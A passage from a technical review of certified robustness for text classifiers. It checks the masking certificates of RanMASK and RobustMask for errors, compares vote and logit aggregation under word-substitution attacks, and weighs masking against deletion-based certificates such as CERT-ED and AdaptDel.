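| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.4% | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 60% | 94.0% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 93.1% | 2 | 1 |

At 10% masking, any given word is visible in 90% of the copies, so a radius of 1 is impossible. Setting β to p cannot produce that radius, which strongly suggests that the loop was reused along with the formula. Subtracting one from each reported radius brings every row within its maximum possible radius.

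Gietz and Kalita argue that their method is more efficient than RanMASK because it reaches the same radius of 1 with 10% masking instead of 40%. But both true radii are 0, so the method has no advantage here. They tested it against attack programs at 30% masking, where it again has no certificate. Those results may still show that the method is a useful defence, but the claim of provable robustness does not cover them.

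The problem is more serious in *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applies random masking to search ranking. To guarantee that an attacker cannot push a low-ranked document into the top results by editing it, Liu, Chen and colleagues need a limit on how far the document's average score can rise. They estimate β from random positions, and their check against the average score repeats RanMASK's experiment with the same outcome.

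When the concern is that an attack will raise a score, β cannot be estimated from the original document, because it is the average score of the exposed copies after the attack and so depends on the words the attacker substitutes. Those may be any words, so the only safe value for β is the highest possible score, 1.

Their bound also contains an extra factor of one divided by the number of possible masks. The proof adds up the probabilities of all exposed masks to get Δ, then multiplies by the probability of a single mask again. A 58-word passage, the average length in their data, has 40,475,358 possible masks when six words are left visible. The formula then implies that replacing one word can raise the average score by less than three billionths.

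A scorer that gives 1 to every masked passage showing the word "best" and 0 to all others disproves this. If an attacker replaces one word of a passage with "best", the average score rises from 0 to 6/58, or about 0.10. With the extra factor, almost any positive gap between two documents looks large enough for a certificate, so the radii that Liu and colleagues compute with it are not guarantees. Their loop also has the same form as RanMASK's and, on the same reading, returns the first number of words that fails.

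### A checklist

These checks apply to any certificate that comes from random masking of a fixed number of words.

1. Compute Δ for the claimed radius at a typical text length. If it is one half or more, reject the claim. For long texts, it is enough to check that the masking rate raised to the power d is above one half.
2. Look at the lowest masking rate in the results. At 40% or less, every radius should be 0. A column of ones there suggests that the program returns the first failing d.
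3. Find out what multiplies Δ. Accept 1, or a proven upper bound that covers every choice of d positions. An average over random positions is not enough.
4. Check that the vote share is a lower confidence bound and not the raw proportion. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this correction essential, because without it a certificate from a finite sample may overstate the radius. If 91 of 100 copies of the 43-word item agree, the raw share of 0.91 suggests a radius of 5, but the lower bound supports only 4.
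5. If the vote counts are available, recompute the radii with β = 1.
6. If the code is available, feed it two invented results for a 43-word text with four visible words and a permitted error of 5%. The two answers together show which fault it has, if any:

| Program | 4,750 of 5,000 agree | All 5,000 agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 5 | 6 |
| Sets β to the vote share | 6 | 6 |
| Returns the first failing d | 6 | 7 |
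| Does both | 7 | 7 |

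## Combining the masked copies by votes or by averaged scores

The certificates described so far count one vote per masked copy. A program can instead average the scores that determine those votes. Zeng and colleagues tested both versions of RanMASK against attack programs. The results differed by at most 3.5 percentage points on unaltered texts, but by as much as 55 points under attack.

### Three ways to combine the copies

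For each masked copy, the base classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label. A logit can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The copy's vote goes to the label with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability.

| Rule | What one copy contributes to a label | Most that replaced words can change the result |
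| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if it is the copy's top label, otherwise 0 | Δ |
| Averaged probabilities | Its probability, between 0 and 1 | Δ |
| Averaged logits | Its logit, which can be any number | No limit |

The proof uses Δ, the chance that a random copy shows a replaced word, and requires only that each copy contribute a value between 0 and 1. Averaged probabilities can therefore be certified too. If a label's average minus Δ is above one half, no permitted substitution can change the predicted label, because the averages of all the labels add up to 1.

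The confidence bound has to change, though. Clopper–Pearson applies to counts of yes-or-no outcomes, whereas a probability can take any value in between. Hoeffding's inequality works for any independent values between 0 and 1. For an average m over n copies and a permitted error α, it gives the lower bound

m − √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

A sharper version of the inequality uses the fact that values with an average close to 1 cannot vary much. Its lower bound is the smallest q for which

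m ln(m/q) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − q)) ≤ ln(1/α) / n.

Here are the bounds for a 43-word news item with four visible words, an average of 0.95 and an α of 5%:

| Copies | Votes, Clopper–Pearson | Probabilities, Hoeffding | Probabilities, sharper version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.931, radius 5 | 0.895, radius 4 | 0.922, radius 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.945, radius 5 | 0.933, radius 5 | 0.942, radius 5 |

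With the sharper version, averaging probabilities needs hardly more copies than voting.

### Which certificate is larger

Suppose there are two labels, and the base classifier gives the right one a probability of exactly 0.6 on every masked copy of the 43-word item. The classifier picks the right label on every copy, so the vote share is 1 and the certified radius reaches the ceiling of six words. The average probability is 0.6, which certifies the label only when Δ is below 0.1. Replacing one word gives a Δ of 0.093 and replacing two gives 0.179, so the certified radius with averaging is one word. Proving that with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 31,000 copies, because 0.093 is only 0.007 below the limit.

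The averaged classifier is easier to fool here. If an attacker replaces two words and the right label's probability drops to 0 on every copy that shows either of them, the average falls to 0.6 × 0.821 = 0.492, and the averaged classifier returns the other label. The vote share falls to 0.821, so the vote still returns the right label.

Averages do better than votes when the copies that vote for the wrong label do so with low confidence. Suppose 80% of the copies give the right label a probability of 0.98 and the other 20% give it 0.45. The vote share of 0.80 certifies three replaced words, while the average of 0.874 certifies four.

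Averaging can also correct a wrong prediction. Suppose "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, and 60% of the words are masked in each copy. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the 40% of copies that show "love" and 0.45 on the rest. The vote returns "negative" by 60 to 40, but the average probability of "positive" is 0.65. The averaged classifier therefore gets the unaltered sentence right, although no certificate is possible because a single replaced word gives a Δ of about 0.4.

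Kumar, Levine and colleagues object in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that a vote counts a copy with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. A classifier can therefore have a large certified radius and still be unsure of its answer on every copy. They average the scores instead and certify how far an attack can lower the average confidence. Their work uses Gaussian noise on images, but averages can be used the same way with masking. If the average probability on the 43-word item is 0.95, it is guaranteed to stay above 0.77 whichever two words an attacker replaces, apart from sampling error.

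Kumar and colleagues also obtain larger radii by using the whole distribution of scores, not just its mean. In their extreme example, the classifier gives the top label a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy of an image. The mean alone can certify only a small radius, because a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest would have the same mean. If every score is known to be 0.55, the certified radius is infinite.

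The gain is much smaller with masking, because the original scores say nothing about copies that show a replaced word. But they do limit how much the attacker can take away. If no copy scored above 0.55 before the attack, each copy that shows a replaced word can lose at most 0.55 rather than 1. The average stays above one half if

0.55 × (1 − Δ) > 0.5,

which allows a Δ of up to 0.091 instead of 0.05. For the 43-word item, this just fails to cover a single replaced word.

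In general, the program can sort the copies by score and assume that the attack cuts the scores of the highest-scoring share Δ to 0. In the example with scores of 0.6, this leaves an average of 0.544 after one replacement, compared with 0.507 under the plain bound. The radius is still 1, but 5,000 copies are now enough to prove it. For this step, Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of scores at once. With 5,000 copies and a 5% chance of error, the true share of copies above any given score is within about 0.02 of the observed share.

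### Why averaged logits have no certificate

A few extreme logits can outweigh all the others. Suppose the right label leads the other by 2 on every copy of the 43-word item, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. An attacker finds a replacement that turns this into a deficit of 20 on the copies that show it. The average lead becomes

0.907 × 2 − 0.093 × 20 = −0.05,

and the wrong label wins. Yet 90.7% of the copies still vote for the right label, and its average probability is still at least 0.80. With logits, one word has changed a result that the vote would protect against six.

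Clipping each copy's lead to between −4 and 4 would restore a guarantee. Replaced words could then lower the average lead by at most 8Δ, so an average lead of 2 is safe as long as Δ is below 0.25, which is enough to certify the prediction against two replaced words. A network's weights may also limit its logits, but a limit far above the usual scores is of little use, because the possible drop in the average lead grows in proportion to the limit.

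RanMASK's certificates therefore cover only the version that combines the masked copies by voting. The version that averages logits, which Zeng and colleagues use in tests, has no certificate.

### How attack programs find the words to change

BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug use the same greedy search as TextFooler. They rank the words by their effect on the score, then change them one at a time, keeping the change that lowers the correct label's score most. To measure a word's effect, BERT-Attack masks the word instead of deleting it, as Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). DeepWordBug changes a few characters in a word instead of replacing the word.

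This search works only if a change that helps the attacker also moves the score. Suppose a program masks 5% of a 43-word news item and labels 100 copies. Almost every copy shows almost the whole text, so the copies behave alike. An attacker replaces three words in turn:

| Words replaced | Average probability of the right label | Votes for the right label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 100 |
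| 2 | 0.55 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 |

With averaged scores, the program can measure progress after every replacement, but with votes the first two replacements seem to do nothing. The program cannot tell them from useless ones, so it would have to find all three at once. There are 12,341 ways to choose three of 43 words, and with 50 candidates for each word this makes about 1.5 billion combinations. The text is just as easy to break as before, but the greedy search no longer finds the replacements that break it.

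Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how close the predictions are to unanimous. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and grows as the labels become more evenly matched. The average over 1,000 AG News texts at the start of a TextFooler attack was 0.006 for SAFER, the method that votes over copies with random synonyms. For RanMASK it was 0.025 at 5% masking, 0.036 at 10%, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%. If this explanation is right, voting should raise robust accuracy most for SAFER and for light masking, and least for heavy masking.

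### Votes and logits on AG News

The results largely fit that prediction. Zeng and colleagues ran the three attack programs on AG News classifiers built on BERT, with these robust accuracies:

| Classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected BERT | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| SAFER, logits | 26.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| SAFER, votes | 78.6% | 63.4% | 78.4% |
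| RanMASK at 5%, logits | 13.2% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| RanMASK at 5%, votes | 68.6% | 63.0% | 77.1% |
| RanMASK at 90%, logits | 47.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| RanMASK at 90%, votes | 51.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |

Voting adds 34 to 55 points over averaging logits for SAFER and 5% masking, but only 5 to 12 points for 90% masking. SAFER and 5% masking look far better than 90% masking with voting but are clearly worse with averaged logits. SAFER also had an advantage against TextFooler because it used the same synonym table as the attack.

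A defender who chose the masking rate based on robust accuracy under voting could therefore pick 5%. At that rate, the certified radius is always 0, and most of the apparent protection disappears once the attacker has a usable score.

Zeng and colleagues also plotted robust accuracy against the masking rate, averaging five training runs. With logits, it generally rises with the rate and jumps between 70% and 90%. With votes, it drops sharply from 5% to 30% masking and then climbs again. The drop fits the same explanation, since the copies start to disagree and give the attack a signal again before masking hides enough words to hinder it much. Zeng and colleagues say both curves peak at 90% masking, but in the table above, 5% masking with votes scores higher than 90% masking with votes against all three programs. They don't explain the difference.

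They recommend voting in deployed systems, because it makes attacks harder, and averaging logits in research that aims to show how well a defence works.

### Other tasks

Their other attack tests use RoBERTa. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. Data augmentation, a common defence without a certificate, trains the model on texts in which words have been replaced by synonyms chosen to mislead it.

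| Data and masking rate | Unprotected | Data augmentation | RanMASK, logits | RanMASK, votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News, 90% | 15.8 / 26.7 / 33.0 | 23.7 / 39.1 / 49.7 | 42.7 / 30.0 / 45.4 | 55.1 / 41.1 / 57.5 |
| SST2, 30% | 5.4 / 6.2 / 17.0 | 9.6 / 16.9 / 23.5 | 8.9 / 9.5 / 21.1 | 12.9 / 11.4 / 27.5 |
| IMDB, 30% | 0.5 / 0.0 / 48.5 | 2.5 / 5.5 / 50.5 | 23.5 / 22.0 / 62.0 | 18.0 / 17.0 / 66.0 |
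| SNLI, 15% | 3.9 / 0.6 / 4.2 | 14.2 / 1.8 / 20.3 | 10.8 / 1.2 / 6.8 | 21.5 / 5.8 / 23.0 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that RanMASK beats existing defences by a wide margin, but that depends on the rule for combining the masked copies. RanMASK beats data augmentation in 11 of these 12 comparisons with votes, but loses 8 of the 12 with logits, the rule they recommend for judging a defence. With logits, heavy masking on AG News still does much better than data augmentation against TextFooler, but light masking on SST2 and SNLI does worse against all three programs.

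Voting did better except on IMDB film reviews, where averaging logits beat it by about five points against both TextFooler and BERT-Attack. This contradicts the paper's caption, which lists voting as best against all three attack programs. All the IMDB figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 reviews rather than the stated 1,000. With 200 reviews, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

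One variant masks improbable words more often but has no certificate. On SST2, it raised accuracy with voting from 12.9% to 23.4% under TextFooler, from 11.4% to 22.8% under BERT-Attack and from 27.5% to 41.7% under DeepWordBug, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Zeng and colleagues give no results for this variant with logits, so some of the gain may again come from hiding the signal.

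Robust accuracy on AG News, like clean accuracy, rises with text length, probably because longer news items have more topic words. With 90% masking, robust accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words and 66.3% for items of more than 50. SST2 shows no such trend.

### Reruns by other groups

*CERT-ED* attacked RanMASK at 90% masking on five datasets. The attack programs could read the classifier's confidence, which in that work is the vote share for a smoothed classifier. Under TextFooler, RanMASK raised robust accuracy over the unprotected model from 22.1% to 48.5% on AG News, from 8.0% to 53.0% on film reviews, from 36.2% to 93.9% on spam, from 64.6% to 90.5% on unreliable news, and from 50.7% to 80.7% on satirical news. Its results were broadly similar under BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. The tasks with the highest robust accuracy also have the largest certified radii,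 so some of this protection is genuine. Testing averaged logits as well would show how much, but *CERT-ED* did not include them.

A slow defence can also look robust only because the attack runs out of time. *CERT-ED* stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Clare, an attack program that can insert words as well as replace them, ran out of time on every satirical news text, so RanMASK's robust accuracy of 91.2% there is just its clean accuracy.

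Hoang and colleagues used RanMASK as a baseline for their defence, AdvFooler, which adds random noise inside the network while it processes a text. They let the attacks change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, and limited the number of queries. Under these limits, unprotected BERT kept 36.8% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 5.6% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, so robust accuracies from different papers are not comparable.

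The table gives their results for TextFooler with BERT as the base model.

| Classifier | AG News | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| RanMASK | 54.6% | 35.8% |
| SAFER | 46.7% | 50.5% |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 49.1% |

RanMASK did best of these on AG News, though it lost about five points of clean accuracy. It did worst of the three defences on IMDB. The ranking is hard to interpret because Hoang and colleagues do not say whether RanMASK and SAFER used voting or averaging, and that choice changed SAFER's results by more than 50 points in the earlier tests.

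They also lowered RanMASK's masking rate on AG News from 90% to 30% and retrained it. Robust accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.6% to 24.1%, below the 36.8% of the unprotected model. The same happened with two other attack programs and with RoBERTa. In all six comparisons, 30% masking was worse than no defence, even though clean accuracy was about three points higher than at 90%. This is strong evidence against choosing a light masking rate to gain clean accuracy, at least on news topics.

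### Protection that comes from noise

Votes hide the signal by rounding each copy's score to 0 or 1. Random masks can also hide it by making the scores noisy. With 100 copies and a vote share of 0.8, the measured share typically varies by about four percentage points from one query to the next. Masking one word of the 43-word item can change the true share by at most 9.3 points, and most words change it much less. The attack program will therefore often rank a useless word above an important one.

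This protection disappears if the classifier uses enough copies. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, trained models on texts with one to five randomly masked words and increased the number of copies from 1 to 50. If masking made the model itself more robust, a steadier average should help the defence, or at least do no harm. Instead the attacks succeeded more often:

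| Masked words | Attack success, 1 copy | Attack success, 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 96.3% |

Moon and colleagues conclude that the robustness of random masking comes "largely from attack obfuscation". The evidence supports this for light masking, including the 13.2% accuracy that RanMASK kept at 5% masking with averaged logits. The conclusion does not extend to 90% masking. At that rate, RanMASK kept 47.3% accuracy with averaged logits and 100 copies, over eight times that of the unprotected model, and a certificate proves part of the protection without reference to any attack. Repeating the experiment at 90% masking with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies would show how much of the remaining protection comes from noise.

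Their own defence, RSMI, adds Gaussian noise inside the network and masks a few of the words that most influence the prediction. They averaged logits in their main tests because votes would have obscured the attack's progress. With BERT as the base model, switching to votes raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 63.2% to 85.4% on AG News and from 56.4% to 77.2% on IMDB. So the effect that Zeng and colleagues found also occurs outside RanMASK and SAFER.

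Noise can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An attack program stops at the first wrong answer, which may come from one unlucky set of masks. Moon and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them again in 1,000 independent runs. In each run, RSMI labelled most of them correctly.

### Attacks that need no scores or average out the noise

An attacker who receives only labels can search in the opposite direction, starting from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label and moving it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. A near-unanimous vote does not hinder this search, because the search does not rely on small changes in a score.

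Hoang and colleagues ran such an attack on AdvFooler. Accuracy under attack was 58.3% for unprotected BERT and between 78.8% and 85.7% for AdvFooler, depending on the amount of noise. To avoid counting attacks that succeeded by chance, they classified each final text five times and used the most common answer.

An attacker can also get around a randomized defence by repeating each query and averaging the answers, a technique known as expectation over transformation. On AG News, the TextFooler attack without repeated queries reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by AdvFooler to 50.1%. With repeated queries and the same total query limit, accuracy rose to 70.2% because the attack ran out of queries before finding enough changes. With ten times the query limit, accuracy fell to 41.0%. Testing with repeated queries but no increase in the limit can therefore make a defence look stronger.

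Hoang and colleagues did not run either attack on RanMASK. I expect the label-only attack would remove much of the apparent advantage of voting at 5% masking, where the model is hardly more robust than an unprotected one. The attack should matter less at 90% masking, and it cannot change the ideal vote within the certified radius. Averaging repeated queries would help an attacker when vote shares are noisy, but it would help less when the vote is nearly unanimous, because detecting a change in vote share from 0.9999 to 0.9995 takes tens of thousands of copies.

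An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need the defended classifier's scores either. Hoang and colleagues attacked the original model with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, and then gave the altered texts to the defended versions. RanMASK kept 85.3% accuracy on AG News and 84.1% on IMDB. Neither votes nor noise could have affected how this attack chose its replacements, so the result is some evidence of real robustness. But the attack didn't account for the masking. A stronger version would average the gradients over many masked copies and look for replacements that work even when most of the text is hidden.

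### Choosing a rule

Voting is the sensible default for certification because the Clopper–Pearson bound is tight and a text can reach the ceiling even if the base classifier is only moderately sure of each copy. Averaging probabilities is worth trying where masked copies often carry weak evidence, as in sentiment, or where users need a guaranteed level of confidence. A defender can compute both from the same copies, compare their certified accuracy on validation texts and choose one before certifying the test set. The certificate has to come from the rule that produces the deployed label, so if averaging certifies a radius of 4 and voting a radius of 3, a label deployed by vote is certified only to 3.

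A deployed filter should use the rule it was certified with, and return only the label if its users do not need the scores. Hiding the scores slows attackers without weakening the certificate. But operators should not rely on that delay when choosing the masking rate, because a better search or a leaked model can remove it.

For testing, averaged logits guide an attack better than votes do, but replacing the vote with them changes both the score that guides the attack and the rule that decides the label. RanMASK's 47.3% robust accuracy at 90% masking is for the averaged classifier. The voting classifier might be more or less robust against an attacker who can see the logits.

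A more informative test would keep the two apart:

1. Let the attack program search with the averaged logits of the masked copies, but count a success only when the vote changes.
2. Use the same masks throughout one search, so that noise does not disturb the ranking of the words.
3. Classify the final text again with several fresh sets of masks, and count the attack as successful only if the label is usually wrong.
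4. Report how many attacks ran out of time or queries, and repeat those with a larger budget.
5. Run a label-only attack as well.

Such a test can also check the certificates. If an attack changes the label by replacing no more words than the certified radius allows, and the wrong label persists in a vote over many thousands of fresh copies, the certificate is false. One false certificate in a thousand texts may result from an unrepresentative random sample of masked copies, but several suggest an error in the program.

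## Choosing between masking, deletion and random replacement

Masking, random replacement and deletion can all support a certificate. Masking hides randomly chosen words, replacement puts random words in their place, and deletion removes them and closes the gaps. All three rely on many of the copies containing nothing the attacker wrote. They differ in how much the base classifier can still read and in which attacks the certificate covers.

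### Random replacement

Lee and colleagues published a certificate for random replacement in 2019, at about the same time as Levine and Feizi's work on masking. Their method keeps each pixel with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different random value. The base classifier receives a full image with no indication of which pixels are original.

In Levine and Feizi's comparison, the median certified radius on handwritten digits was 4 pixels with random replacement and 8 with masking. On ImageNet it was 1 with replacement and 16 with masking. The ImageNet figures understate the gap because the radius of 1 comes from Lee and colleagues, who count each colour channel as a separate pixel. It covers a change to the red, green or blue value of one pixel, while the radius of 16 covers changes to all three values in 16 pixels.

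Levine and Feizi explain the gap by calculating how much information each copy carries about the original image. They take an image with 150,528 colour values and assume, for simplicity, that every possible image is equally likely. If random replacement keeps 10% of the values, certifying against one changed value requires a vote share of about 0.596. With the same vote share, masking can leave 14,521 values visible, or 9.6%. At 8 bits each, these values carry 116,168 bits of information. The copy with random replacements carries about 50,590 bits, although it keeps slightly more of the original values.

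Replacement supplies fewer bits than masking because it doesn't show which values are real. When a program keeps 10% of the values, this uncertainty removes about 0.47 bits per position, almost regardless of how many values are possible. The loss matters less for words because each word supplies more bits than a colour value. With a vocabulary of 50,265 equally likely words, masking would supply 1.56 bits per position and replacement 1.09, a loss of 30%, compared with almost 60% for colour values.

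These figures are only a rough guide, because real text is far from random. A language model can detect that some random words are out of place, but others will look like evidence of the text's topic. For example, a sports item with four real words and 39 random ones may well contain "shares" or "minister", which suggest other topics.

Random replacement barely improves the certificate. If the program draws the random words independently of the words they replace, Δ is the same as for independent masking, so the same vote share gives the same radius. With pixels, a more exact calculation lowers the threshold slightly, from 0.6 to the 0.596 given above, because the random value sometimes matches the one the attacker chose. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the difference is negligible.

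### How deletion covers added and removed words

Random deletion removes words without marking their places. "I truly like this movie" might become "I like movie". Huang and colleagues developed the method in *RS-Del* for malware detectors, which classify a program file from its bytes. *CERT-ED* adapted it to text.

Suppose an attacker inserts "hardly" into "I like this movie", and the program deletes each word with 90% probability. In 90% of the copies "hardly" is gone, and what remains is the original sentence with words randomly deleted. A label that had a vote share of p on the original sentence therefore keeps a share of at least 0.9p.

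If p is 0.95, inserting one word can lower the share to as little as 0.855, removing one to 0.944 and substituting one to 0.85. Substitution does the most damage because it removes an original word and adds one chosen by the attacker. Huang and colleagues prove that substitution is also the worst case when the attacker can make more edits, so the certified radius for arbitrary edits equals the radius for substitutions alone.

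Splitting "worthwhile" into "worth while" voids a masking certificate. Under a deletion certificate, the split counts as two edits (a substitution and an insertion), so a radius of 2 covers it. Moving a word from one end of the text to the other also counts as two edits.

Text-CRS also offers certificates against insertion and deletion, but *CERT-ED* calculates that they cannot guarantee a prediction against one deletion at an arbitrary position. The certificates only cover changes that move words by a limited total distance, which is at most n for a model with n word positions. If a text fills all n positions, deleting its first word moves each of the other n − 1 words by one place and the emptied slot by n − 1 places. The total is 2(n − 1), which exceeds n when n is above 2.

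### Counting the texts that a certificate covers

A deletion radius of 3 covers every text that a masking radius of 3 covers, and many others. *CERT-ED* compares certificates by counting the texts each one covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. For a 38-word news item, one substitution can produce about 1.9 million texts, while one edit of any kind can produce about 3.9 million.

This count depends far more on the radius than on the kinds of edit allowed. For the same item, going from three substitutions to four multiplies the count by about 440,000, while allowing insertions and deletions at a radius of 3 multiplies it by between four and five.

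A certificate that covers more texts can therefore be less useful. On AG News with 90% of the words hidden, the median radius was 4 with masking and 3 with deletion, and the median masking certificate covered about 18,000 times as many texts as the median deletion certificate. But none of the texts covered by the masking certificate contains an added word, so the deletion certificate is more useful for a spam filter when senders pad their messages.

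*CERT-ED* reports that deletion certificates for satirical news cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as masking certificates at the same accuracy. This ratio amounts to fewer than two additional edited words, because the articles have 385 words on average and each additional edit multiplies the number of texts covered by several million.

### Results on five text collections

*CERT-ED* trained RoBERTa classifiers with masking and with deletion. The table shows clean accuracy, median certified radius and the time to certify one text when 90% of the words are masked or deleted.

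| Task | Average words | Masking | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 92.4%, 4, 4.0 s | 91.7%, 3, 2.4 s |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 86.9%, 2, 13.3 s | 88.3%, 2, 3.3 s |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 97.7%, 6, 13.9 s | 97.8%, 6, 3.3 s |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 97.9%, 6, 14.6 s | 98.3%, 6, 4.8 s |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 92.1%, 4, 17.8 s | 93.2%, 5, 5.8 s |

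*CERT-ED* concludes that deletion is better on all five tasks except AG News. Across rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, deletion had the higher clean accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons and covered more texts in 12.

The median radii are much closer. They are equal in nine of the 15 comparisons, larger for deletion in three and larger for masking in three. One of the three comparisons that favor deletion is with the 95% masking run on film reviews, where training failed. A defender concerned only with substitutions gets about the same radius either way, so the main reasons to choose deletion are its wider coverage and its speed.

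Certification is about three times faster with deletion, because a copy with 90% of its words deleted is a tenth as long. The saving is smallest on AG News, where the texts are already short. Training is also faster, taking 6.4 hours instead of 14 on AG News and 2.7 hours instead of 10 on satirical news.

*CERT-ED* attributes masking's success on AG News to the dataset's short texts. A masked copy shows how long the text is and where each visible word stood. Deletion discards this information, so two words from opposite ends of a text can end up side by side. In long texts, the many mask symbols may confuse the classifier enough to outweigh this advantage.

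Results by text length support this explanation. The next table gives clean accuracy at the 90% rate for the shortest and longest quarters of the texts in each test set.

| Task | Quarter | Average words | Masking | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | Shortest | 27 | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| News topics | Longest | 51 | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Film reviews | Shortest | 92 | 89.6% | 88.9% |
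| Film reviews | Longest | 461 | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Spam | Shortest | 74 | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Spam | Longest | 396 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Unreliable news | Shortest | 85 | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| Unreliable news | Longest | 404 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Satirical news | Shortest | 353 | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Satirical news | Longest | 417 | 89.7% | 91.4% |

Masking was more accurate than deletion in all five groups that average under 100 words, while deletion was more accurate in four of the five longer groups. Some of the gaps mean little, such as the one for short spam, where the two methods differ by a single message. But for both film reviews and unreliable news, masking was more accurate on shorter texts and deletion on longer ones, so the kind of task cannot fully explain the pattern.

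The model's input limit may add to the effect. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, so a 900-word review full of mask symbols is truncated, while the 90 words left after deletion fit easily.

### A clearer win on malware

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues compared masking with deletion on a test set of about 14,000 Windows files. When both methods hid the same share of the bytes, deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Deletion's radius covers all edits, while masking's covers only substitutions, so deletion did better even for a defender concerned only with substitutions. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the median radius was 137 bytes and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the unprotected detector.

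The formulas for the two certificates cannot explain this, because most of these files are so long that Δ is practically the same whether the program hides a fixed number of bytes or hides each byte independently at random. The base classifier must therefore have labelled shortened files correctly more often than masked ones.

The detector's design may explain this, since it reads a file in separate windows of 500 bytes. Masking 95% of the bytes leaves about 25 real bytes in each window, while deleting 95% fills each window with 500 real bytes from a stretch of about 10,000. Training on masked files also took 90 passes through the data to converge instead of 50, and Huang and colleagues had to limit the size of some updates to keep training stable.

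Pretraining with the mask symbol may be why the two methods are so much closer on text.

### Fitting the rate to the length of the text

A fixed deletion rate may leave long texts with more words than the classifier needs. *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, raises the rate for long texts. It uses either a chosen minimum or 1 − k/h, whichever is larger, where h is the number of words in the text and k is the average number kept at that rate. For film reviews with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A 460-word review then keeps about 23 words instead of 46, while a 100-word review still keeps about ten.

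Compared with a fixed 90%, this raised the mean certified radius from 2.35 to 2.86 on film reviews, from 5.03 to 6.25 on spam and from 4.94 to 5.65 on unreliable news. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on each dataset.

A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes k separately for each range of lengths. Its mean radius was 12.35 on spam, where accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and 10.69 on unreliable news, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Certifying a spam message took 1.9 seconds, about a seventh of the time masking takes.

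Much of this larger gain comes from deleting more words overall. In *CERT-ED*, a fixed rate of 95% had given a median radius of 10 on both tasks. With its minimum raised to 95%, the simple rule reached mean radii of 11.58 and 9.64 and was more accurate than AdaptDel+ on both. Huang and colleagues report that their methods increase the number of texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but their baseline is a fixed rate of 90%. On these two tasks, that increase corresponds to about five more edits.

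When an attacker adds a word that changes the deletion rate, the original text could still produce the copies without that word, but their relative probabilities change. For each possible mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the program calculates the new length and deletion rate. It then assumes the worst case, in which the label's votes came from the copies whose probability falls most.

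Masking needs no new proof, since substitutions leave the text's length unchanged. Similarly, Huang and colleagues note that Cohen and colleagues' standard certificate for Gaussian noise on images already covers noise that depends on image size.

Masking could therefore use the AdaptDel rule unchanged. A spam filter might leave 5% of the words in each copy visible, but never more than 11, which is 5% of an average message. For a 396-word message, this would lower the number of visible words from 20 to 11 and raise the largest possible radius from 13 to 23. Messages of average length or shorter would keep their current certificates.

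The classifier would then have to recognise spam from 11 words among 385 mask symbols, which it may not be able to do. Masked copies would also stay at full length, so masking would bring no speedup. Huang and colleagues tested masking only at a fixed rate of 90%, so we don't know how much of AdaptDel's advantage a variable masking rate could match.

### Which method to use

The choice should depend first on what the attacker can do. Anyone who writes a message can usually add a word to it, so deletion is the better default for spam, abuse and most other free text. Deletion is also better for long documents and when computing time is limited.

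Masking suits inputs whose number of words cannot change, such as a record with a fixed set of one-word fields. It is also worth considering for texts under about 100 words when the main concern is misspellings or swapped words. On AG News at the 90% rate, masking's radius was one word larger and its accuracy was 0.7 points higher. This gain is modest and masking loses all protection from insertions, so a defender should be confident that insertions are not a threat.

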